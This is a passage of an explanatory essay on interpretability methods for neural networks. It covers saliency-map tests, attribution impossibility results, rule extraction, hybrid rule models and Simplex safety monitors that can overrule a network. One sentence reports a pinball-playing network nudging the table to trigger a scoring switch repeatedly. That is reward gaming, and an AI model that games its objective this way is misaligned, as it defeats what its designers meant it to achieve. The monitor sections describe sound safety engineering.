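Most language models are transformers, which compute attention weights that control how much each position draws on the others. Sundararajan and colleagues, writing about an older type of network, objected early on to treating such weights as a saliency map, because a word can also influence the output by other routes. Sarpong and Commey cite later work in which different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions. One remedy, attention rollout, averages each layer's table of weights with the identity matrix, which represents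 information that stays in place, and multiplies the results across layers. Another extends LRP to transformers, so that the score also passes back through the non-attention parts of the network. Researchers can also attribute an output to a model's internal features instead of the input words.

All these scores can hide interactions between inputs, such as the words in a sentence. Suppose a model of film reviews gives "bad" a score of −1, "not" a score of 0 and "not bad" a score of 0.5. SHAP then assigns 0.75 to "not" and −0.25 to "bad". These values correctly add up to 0.5, but a reader would take "not" for a word of praise, when it only reverses the word after it.

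## When can a saliency map be trusted?

The methods in the last section disagree about a network with only two inputs, and looking at their maps could not settle the disagreement. For several years, researchers mostly judged methods by eye, preferring those whose maps seemed sharp and sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested methods by destroying what a network had learned and measuring how much its maps changed. If a map stays the same, it can't contain information about what the network learned.

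### Maps of ruined networks

The weight-randomisation test replaces a network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output towards the input, and computes a new saliency map after each stage. Adebayo and colleagues ran it in 17 stages on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. They also ran it on smaller convolutional and fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared the original and new maps by the rank order of the pixels and by visual similarity.

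In the label-randomisation test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of those images. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it was no better than chance. If a method's maps reflect the relationship between images and labels, its maps for this network should differ from those for a network trained on the correct labels.

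The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. Their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. Even for a network that had memorised random labels, Guided Backpropagation gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The braking network shows part of the reason. Suppose we replace its output weights, 1 and −1, with 0.3 and −2. At s = 0.9 and d = 0.6, the gradient changes from (1, −2) to (−1.4, −2.3), so more speed now lowers the score. Guided Backpropagation changes from (2, −1) to (0.6, −0.3). These values have the same proportions, and software usually rescales a map before drawing it, so the two Guided Backpropagation maps would look identical. The map would change if the new weights had different signs from the old ones, so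 two hidden units are too few to reproduce the full effect. For large networks, Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work that found Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. The pixels' rank order also stayed similar when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but when they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, while a bright pixel usually gets a nonzero score. So the outline comes from the photograph, and the network's contribution is largely in the signs, which many heat maps leave out.

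Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The images were strikingly similar, so someone who expects a bird classifier to use the bird's outline could easily accept either as an explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result of the weight test depends on the task. A digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a correct map and a map of a random network may both show the digit. They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.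 Guided Backpropagation now passed the test, since its map for the trained network covered only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both pictures.

Guided Backpropagation therefore does respond to the weights in some cases. But for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, it can still produce the same map for a working network and a ruined one. Yona and Greenfeld also doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones once the tasks are varied enough. Failing the test on a given task is a good reason to reject a method for that task, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network somehow.

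### Erasing what the map marks

If a saliency map is faithful, erasing the inputs it ranks highest should change the output a lot. The deletion test removes parts of the image from highest score to lowest and records the network's confidence after each step. With a faithful map, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a large area is better. Neither test needs a person to judge the map, but someone has to choose how to remove parts of the image.

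For the braking network, this decision reverses the result even though the network and the car stay the same. The score at s = 0.9 and d = 0.6 is 0.7. If removing an input means setting it to 0, removing speed first lowers the score to 0, while removing distance first raises it to 1.8, so a map that ranks speed highest does better on the test. If removing distance instead means setting it to 1, a clear road, then removing distance first lowers the score to −0.1, slightly below the 0 from removing speed first, so a map that ranks distance highest does better.

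Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the same problem on breast MRI scans. Their transformer sorted scans into malignant, benign and no lesion, and they used 1,022 samples, of which 116 were for testing. They removed image patches in 5% steps and compared four kinds of removal. "Black" and "white" patches had intensities outside the range of the test scans, and a third kind used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the picture alone and prevented the transformer from drawing on the patch at all. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

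| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map was barely better than a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse, probably because the patches make a scan so unlike the training data that confidence collapses wherever they are. With attention masking, every map in the table clearly beat the random order. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, also changed places between columns, but this is less important because the differences between them are well within the margins of error.

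Even in the better version of the test, comparing a class-specific map with a general one partly measures access to the class label, not just how well each map shows the evidence. The strongest maps were specific to one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than most of the other methods. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the test scans. A map can be faithful to a poor model, so this doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger model.

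Remove-and-retrain tests try to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training image, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much accuracy drops. According to Poolpol and colleagues, the benchmark that introduced this idea found that several attribution methods performed close to random rankings.

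However, the new network isn't the one that the map explained. Suppose drivers in the training data keep a longer distance at higher speeds. If engineers delete speed and retrain, the new braking network can partly infer speed from distance and may lose little accuracy, even though the original relied heavily on speed. The test then measures how much information the data contain without speed. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, for instance when deleting a bird leaves a bird-shaped gap. Poolpol and colleagues cite later work showing that replacing deleted inputs with a fixed value distorts such results. This finding led to ROAD, a method that fills the gaps with more realistic values.

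### What attributions cannot reveal

People usually want to draw a conclusion from a saliency map, for example that a higher income would get a loan approved, or that a watermark on an X-ray doesn't affect the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods, the attributions alone can't support such conclusions.

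The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the score and the baseline score, as described in the last section. It is linear here if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

The difficulty appears even in a function with one input. Between the baseline x = 0 and the actual input x = 1, the function f(x) = x rises by 1, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1. A function that rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x also goes from 0 to 1, so x gets the same attribution, even though the function is falling at x = 1. The attribution is correct in both cases, but we can't tell from it whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. Linearity extends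 the argument to models with many inputs, because we can put such a bend in the part of the model that depends only on one input.

Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions to generalise this. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black baseline usually does. Second, the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. Then, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the set has both.

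Suppose a user looks at an attribution and applies some rule to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the probability, in the worst case, that the rule accepts "rising" when the model rises, and sensitivity the corresponding probability of concluding "falling" when it falls. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit, so no rule can do better than guessing.

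This can happen in the braking network too. With a stationary car on a clear road as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave distance an attribution of +0.62. At the actual input, the slope of the braking score with respect to distance is −2, so a slightly longer distance would lower the score. An engineer might infer the opposite from the positive attribution.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in nearly all cases. The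 gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people read heat maps by region.

Their remedy is to ask the network directly. To find out whether the output depends on an input, change the input and run the network again. If we know a limit L on how fast the output can change, we can calculate how many runs are enough. For one input that varies over a range δ, and a change in output of at least ε, n random trials detect the dependence with probability

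1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give about 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That is affordable for one suspected watermark and hopeless for a whole photograph, so an engineer still needs some way of deciding what to test.

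Several uses of attributions remain valid despite the theorem. The gradient correctly describes how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. Integrated Gradients still divides the difference between a score and a baseline score among the input features, so it suits users who want exactly that. In a model that is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, all the common methods show how the output responds. The theorem does not cover methods without completeness, such as Grad-CAM, but this is not evidence that they work.

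### Rankings of correlated inputs

A ranking can also fail because two inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose a car measures its speed with both a wheel sensor and satellite positioning. Two training runs with different random starts may produce networks that brake equally well, even though one relies mostly on the wheel sensor and the other mostly on the satellite signal.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts the more important feature in a given model first, and a stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A complete ranking decides every pair and allows no ties, which is a different meaning of "complete" from the one in the last section. The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one speed sensor above the other, and a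 stable ranking must use that order for both networks, so the ranking is wrong for one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, the ranking of features by attribution was unstable between training runs. A lender that has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan might name income as the main reason after one training run and the debt-to-income ratio after another. As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the attributions over many retrained models and report a tie where two features are interchangeable. With at least 25 models, the order of a pair of features reversed less than 1% of the time. However, the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so an investigator who wants to know why a particular car failed to brake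 needs the attributions of the network in that car.

The theorem doesn't make a single network's attributions wrong, and it allows stable comparisons between groups of inputs. For example, the finding that speed, however measured, matters more than distance may hold in every training run. Something similar probably applies to images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The order in which two adjacent pixels are ranked means little, but a comparison between the bird and the sky might stay the same across training runs.

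### Can maps warn people about errors?

In medicine, people often hope that a saliency map will reveal a model's mistake by highlighting the wrong area. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors*, an ultrasound study, advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat map focused beyond the tumour's edge.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a similar rule on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from one US hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per model across that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was whether one X-ray showed one finding, such as fluid around the lungs. For each map, they divided the share of the attribution on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. If the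 rule worked, this ratio would be higher for correct findings than for false alarms.

At the training hospital, the map score was almost useless. The probability that a correct finding had a higher score than a false alarm was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own confidence, measured as the distance from the decision threshold, reached 0.646 and 0.660. Chapagai and colleagues then built an error detector from confidence at the training hospital and added the map score, which improved the detector by no more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, the map score was somewhat informative about the convolutional network's errors, but the relationship was the reverse of that at the training hospital, so adding the score made the detector worse.

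These maps had passed the weight-randomisation test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. But a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights the chest just as it does for a real finding. Keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's positive findings in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

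Chapagai and colleagues did not test any readers, and a radiologist can judge more than whether a map highlights the chest or somewhere outside it. But inspecting the maps more closely might not help. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists had marked.

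*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with doctors and describes this kind of evaluation as methodologically fragile. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Results were more encouraging for explanations that show similar cases or named concepts, which several studies linked to improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures.

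Two individual studies are more favourable to maps, although neither is strong evidence. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. A larger fall is desirable in these cases, but the standard errors were large. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 images when they saw Grad-CAM maps. They had already read the same scans without the maps, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The study also had fewer than ten clinicians, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as a high risk of bias.

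Saliency maps might be better suited to finding a fault in a whole model than to catching a single error. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in training images and then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues and told the others nothing. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

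For models that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions. It was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had received a warning. The maps made people less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject a defective model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had received a warning and saw a concept-based explanation.

On hand X-rays with a planted hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each saliency map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for a model that used the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a model that did not. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for both models, so it was the best at finding the tag but also the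 most prone to false positives. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods detected it reliably.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a milder conclusion, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. It scores a method by how much its explanations differ between a model that uses the cue and one that doesn't. Such a difference shows that the explanations contain information about the cue, but an engineer who has only one model, of unknown quality, has no cue-free model to compare it with.

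### Faults that maps did uncover

In the best-known success, saliency maps revealed a flaw to researchers who weren't looking for a particular cue. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two image classifiers that both recognised horses well. The maps marked the horse and rider for the neural network, but for an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, they marked a small tag in the lower left corner of certain pictures that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

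The map alone only gave reason to suspect that the older classifier relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The older classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a model directly in this way, and the map had narrowed thousands of possible edits to one.

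In another case, a neural network had learned to play computer pinball better than humans. The maps showed that the flippers had no relevance to its moves. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and found that the network was nudging the table so that the ball passed over a scoring switch again and again. A real pinball table would have ended the game after a few nudges.

People can't inspect a map for every image, so the same researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes maps for a whole class of images and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. For horses it found four groups, two of which centred on the source tag. It also revealed a fault in the neural network that had looked sensible on horses. Some aeroplane pictures had artificial borders to make them square, and the network was using the plain blue of these borders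 as evidence for an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed the fault by filling the borders differently, which strongly affected the network's output.

Saliency maps seem to reveal a planted cue easily when its position is fixed. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to use a marker in one corner of the image, and its accuracy was 98% on marked images but only 63% on clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the map fell on the marker 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. An engineer who saw a map highlighting an empty corner would have reason to investigate.

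Saliency maps are less helpful when an error comes from a missing cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to associate sheep with a red patch in the training pictures. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and the Grad-CAM map could not show the cause because the patch was absent from the picture. The researchers found the cause by searching for the training images that had most influenced the mistake, which were pictures of sheep with the red patch.

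## Can rules replace a network, or share its work?

Unlike a saliency map, an if-then rule states how the inputs lead to the output, and a person can apply it to a new input without running the network. Engineers usually either extract rules from a trained network, perhaps to replace it, or let rules decide some cases and leave the rest to the network. The simplest rules use raw inputs such as speed and distance, but in some systems a network first supplies the rules with concepts like "red light".

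### Extracting rules from a trained network

Researchers published the first rule-extraction method in 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and finds that most methods suit only shallow networks. It distinguishes accuracy, how often the rules give the right answer, from fidelity, how often they give the same answer as the network. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

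The first section's rule for the braking network, "brake if s is greater than 0.25 + d/2", has a fidelity of 87.5% if all combinations of speed and distance are equally common. It brakes whenever the network does, and also in another eighth of all cases. The rule "brake if s > 0.5 and d ≤ 0.5" has the same fidelity, but its only errors are failures to brake when the network would, which occur in an eighth of all cases. An engineer who knew only the fidelity could not tell which rule was more dangerous.

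With one more condition, the first rule reproduces every decision of the braking network: "Brake if s > 0.25 + d/2 and s > 2d − 0.5." Most extraction methods look for simpler conditions that compare a single input with a fixed number. These are easier to read, but they can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps, and finer steps need more rules.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its answers. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input:

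1. Generate inputs, run the network on them and record its answers.
2. Find the question that best separates the answers.
3. In each branch, generate more inputs that fit the questions so far, and run the network on those.
4. Split the branch where another question promises the largest gain in fidelity, and repeat until the tree reaches a size limit.

For the braking network, the first question might be "is s > 0.5?". The network brakes in 62.5% of the cases above that speed and 12.5% of those below it. Asking "is d ≤ 0.5?" in the faster branch then isolates a region where the network always brakes. Each path through the tree is a rule, and this path is the second rule above. Unlike a method with a fixed dataset, TREPAN generates its own inputs, so it does not run short of examples deep in the tree.

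Decompositional methods look inside the network. DeepRED starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the value of every hidden unit.
2. Learn a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer, and turn it into rules with terms such as "h1 > 0.9".
3. For each term, mark the examples for which it is true, and learn a tree that predicts this from the layer before.
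4. Replace each term with the new rules, and repeat until only inputs remain.

REM-D follows the same steps with a newer tree-learning program and uses less memory.

Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Iqbal, 2011) describes HERETIC, which learns a decision tree for each unit, substitutes the trees' rules into one another and simplifies the result. HERETIC requires units that are almost fully on or off, so the network needs special training. Calling it eclectic is debatable, since DeepRED also learns trees from hidden units and counts as decompositional.

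### Why the rules multiply

On the braking network, DeepRED might find the rule "brake if h1 > 0.9 and h2 ≤ 0.4", which is correct because h1 − h2 must then exceed 0.5. Suppose it then finds two rules for each term:

- h1 > 0.9 if s > 0.7 and d ≤ 0.5, or if s > 0.9 and d ≤ 0.9
- h2 ≤ 0.4 if s ≤ 0.9 and d ≤ 0.5, or if d ≤ 0.4

Both terms have to hold, so DeepRED must pair each rule for h1 with each rule for h2, which makes four rules. One can never apply because it requires s to be both above 0.9 and at most 0.9. Another covers only cases that a third already covers. Simplification can remove these two, but deeper networks produce far more combinations. If every term turns into two rules of two terms each, a two-term rule becomes 4 rules after one layer, 64 after two and 16,384 after three.

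*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) proposed ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this multiplication. It learns rules that predict the network's answer from each hidden layer, then translates each rule's whole condition at once. In the example, it would mark the inputs for which "h1 > 0.9 and h2 ≤ 0.4" is true and learn one set of rules to identify them, so the numbers of translated rules add up instead of multiplying.

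They compared ECLAIRE with REM-D (a slightly improved DeepRED) and with a pedagogical method that trains C5.0, a standard tree-learning program, on the network's answers. The networks had two to five hidden layers. The table gives the number of rules and their fidelity, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Pedagogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 9,150 (88.1%) | 3,337 (88.2%) | 87 (91.4%) | 1 (53.0%) |
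| Breast cancer subtype | 4,141 (92.3%) | 1,573 (92.3%) | 48 (94.7%) | 22 (93.0%) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 5,143 (81.0%) | 3,617 (81.1%) | 396 (87.4%) | 58 (85.4%) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 263 (86.4%) | 1,183 (87.3%) | 1,485 (94.6%) | 151 (94.1%) |
| Letter recognition | 16,203 (4.1%) | 13,144 (4.0%) | 1,219 (55.7%) | 468 (60.3%) |

DeepRED's rule counts also varied widely. On the XOR task, their standard deviation was about 16,000, larger than the average. Its low count on MiniBooNE came from heavy pruning, and most runs took more than six hours without it.

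The XOR task is the best case for looking inside a network. The right answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs rounds up to 1, and the other eight inputs are irrelevant. Testing any single input doesn't help at first, so the pedagogical method found no useful rule. On three of the other four tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was only 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the pedagogical method's. On letters it was almost 5 points lower, and on all four tasks ECLAIRE needed at least twice as many rules.

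Iqbal questions why pedagogical methods train a tree on the answers of an imperfect network when the original data are available. The objection is a good one if the tree is meant to replace the network, but a tree meant to explain the network has to learn from it. On the four practical tasks in the table, C5.0 was more accurate when trained on the network's answers for two and on the original labels for the other two.

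Replacing the network with rules also lowers accuracy. The breast cancer network was right 97.9% of the time, while ECLAIRE's rules were right 94.1% of the time and so made nearly three times as many errors. For letters, accuracy fell from 95% to 56%, or to 65% when ECLAIRE could also learn rules directly from the inputs. The larger rule sets are not easy to understand either. The 1,485 rules for MiniBooNE contain about 8,600 conditions, and the answer comes from a vote among all the rules that apply. Extraction seems most useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, where 20 to 50 rules can summarise most of what the network does.

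### Giving the easy cases to rules

Extracted rules become numerous because they have to cover every case. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, instead uses rules only where they do about as well as the black box. The resulting hybrid rule set checks its positive rules first and answers yes if any of them applies. Otherwise, it checks its negative rules and answers no if any of those applies. If no rule applies, the black box makes the prediction.

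Transparency, in this literature, is the share of cases that the rules decide. It ranges from 0 for a network alone to 1 for a complete set of rules. The rules are a form of built-in interpretability for the cases they cover, because they make those decisions themselves and so describe them faithfully.

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, choose the rules R that minimise

Λ(R) = ℓ(R) + α₁Ω(R) − α₂E(R)

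where ℓ is the error rate of the whole system, Ω is the number of conditions in the rules, and E is the transparency. The user sets α₁ and α₂ to decide how much brevity and transparency are worth in errors. The search starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time, sometimes accepting a worse set early on so that it does not get stuck. It leaves the network unchanged and needs only its answers on the training data.

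A rule could fix the braking network's failure to stop slow cars close to an obstacle. Consider two rules:

- Positive: if d ≤ 0.1 and s > 0, brake.
- Negative: if d ≥ 0.75, do not brake.

The negative rule changes no decisions, because the network never brakes at those distances. The positive rule changes the decision for slow cars near an obstacle, which are 2.75% of all cases if every combination of speed and distance is equally common. Together the rules decide 35% of cases, and the network decides the rest.

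Suppose the network is wrong only in the 2.75% of cases that the positive rule corrects. With α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.1, the network alone scores 0.0275. Adding both rules gives no errors, three conditions and a transparency of 0.35, for a better total of 0 + 0.03 − 0.035 = −0.005. But if α₁ is 0.03, the total with both rules rises to 0.055, and using no rules is best. The search would then drop the rule that prevents collisions, because the objective counts a collision the same as any other error. An engineer who knows a rule is necessary for safety should therefore write it in by hand.

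### How much accuracy the rules cost

Wang measured how much transparency the rules could reach without any loss of accuracy. It was about 90% for predicting credit card defaults and 65% to 82%, depending on the black box, for predicting whether former prisoners would reoffend. It was only 10% to 26% for predicting hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. None of these models needed more than five rules.

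Wang and Lin obtained similar results. In 71.6% of cases in a census dataset, two rules decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The hybrid was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. In 80% of cases in a survey about young people's exposure to violence, two rules decided whether a person would commit an offence. The hybrid's accuracy there was 90.6%, compared with 90.4% for the black box. On two other datasets, about shopping coupons and police searches, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

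On the census data, a decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also reached 85.0% by itself, with a transparency of 1, so the hybrid's only advantage was its shorter rules. The hybrid did better on the survey, where the best small tree or rule model reached 88.6%.

Most of these black boxes were also collections of decision trees. Wang's two tests with neural networks had mixed results. For restaurant reviews, lists of words such as "delicious" and "horrible" decided 43% of cases with no loss of accuracy, although the network was right only 76% of the time. For medical fundraising campaigns, a network predicted failure with 96% accuracy, but a hybrid whose rules decided 82% of cases was right only 77% of the time. The network had an advantage in this comparison because it used the first week's donations, while the rules used only facts available at the campaign's launch.

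The random search also gives inconsistent results. When Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) repeated it with identical settings in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, they got very different levels of transparency. Their method, HybridCORELS, searches systematically for the best list of rules that meets a required minimum transparency on the training data. On two of three datasets, it reached a transparency of about 0.7 with no loss of accuracy. On the third, which concerned reoffending, three rules covering 43% of cases made the system more accurate than the black box alone. Ferry and colleagues suggest that simple rules can prevent a complex model from fitting noise.

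### A monitor that can overrule the network

Hybrid rule sets use rules where the rules are accurate, whereas the Simplex architecture uses them where the network might be dangerous. Engineers developed Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has a high-performance controller (which can be a neural network), a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller needs no guarantees, because the baseline controller and the decision module are responsible for safety.

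The guarantee depends on recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as a safe state from which the baseline controller can keep the system in recoverable states. The decision module lets the network act only if the next state will also be recoverable, and otherwise the baseline controller takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe, whatever the network outputs.

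The rule "brake if d ≤ 0.1" does not provide this guarantee. Suppose a car at speed s needs a distance of s²/2 to stop. At s = 0.6 that is 0.18, so a rule that waits until 0.1 acts too late if the network has failed to brake. The monitor must also allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 units of time, the car travels another 0.06 before the next check, so the monitor must take over at a distance of 0.24, or earlier if the network could speed the car up between checks. At s = 0.2, where the network never brakes, the monitor takes over at 0.04 and the car stops in time.

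Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems*, built such a system for a small rover that a neural network drove down a corridor. The monitor used only laser measurements of distance. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the rover's speed and the rover still completed the course. The monitor and the network ran on the same board but in separate virtual machines, so that an intruder who took over the network's machine could not change the monitor.

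These tests show that the design works in practice, but they do not meet the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. Nesti and colleagues set the rover's distance thresholds by experiment. They kept the side thresholds small to avoid needless stops, partly because the network normally never commands more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack broke that assumption. In a second system, which balanced a pendulum, the monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, to save computing time. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, but report that omitting it never caused a failure in their experiments.

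A monitor that switches to the baseline controller too early wastes the network's abilities, and a sudden switch can be disruptive. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore blends the two controllers' outputs with changing weights. In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the network and to retrain it after an unsafe command. Nesti and colleagues return control only when the pendulum is well inside the safe region, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

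### Who decides the hard cases?

The main objection to dividing the work is that the rules take the easy cases and leave the network to decide the hard ones, where people most want an explanation. Published examples support this. Wang and Lin's census model has rules only for predicting a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. One of Wang's models for the survey of young people has a single rule, which decides 78% of cases by predicting that the person will not offend. Every prediction that someone will offend comes from the black box, without a reason. The model's transparency of 78% counts all cases equally, regardless of what is at stake in each.

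In reply, Wang compares the system to a hospital where junior staff treat textbook cases and send unusual ones to specialists. The comparison is only partly convincing because a patient can ask a specialist for reasons. Ferry and colleagues propose that a committee of experts review the decisions that no rule covers. This is practical if there are few such decisions, but with a transparency of 0.7 and 1,000 decisions a day, the committee would have to review 300. Engineers can also train the black box to concentrate on the cases no rule covers, which improved accuracy on those cases by up to 2.3 percentage points in Ferry and colleagues' tests. Wang and Lin suggest explaining these cases post hoc, but this brings back the doubts about whether such explanations are faithful.

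Still, engineers can use the division to see exactly which decisions have no readable reason and to decide where to focus testing and review. They can also use the network's own confidence to pick cases for review, provided that confidence is reliable.

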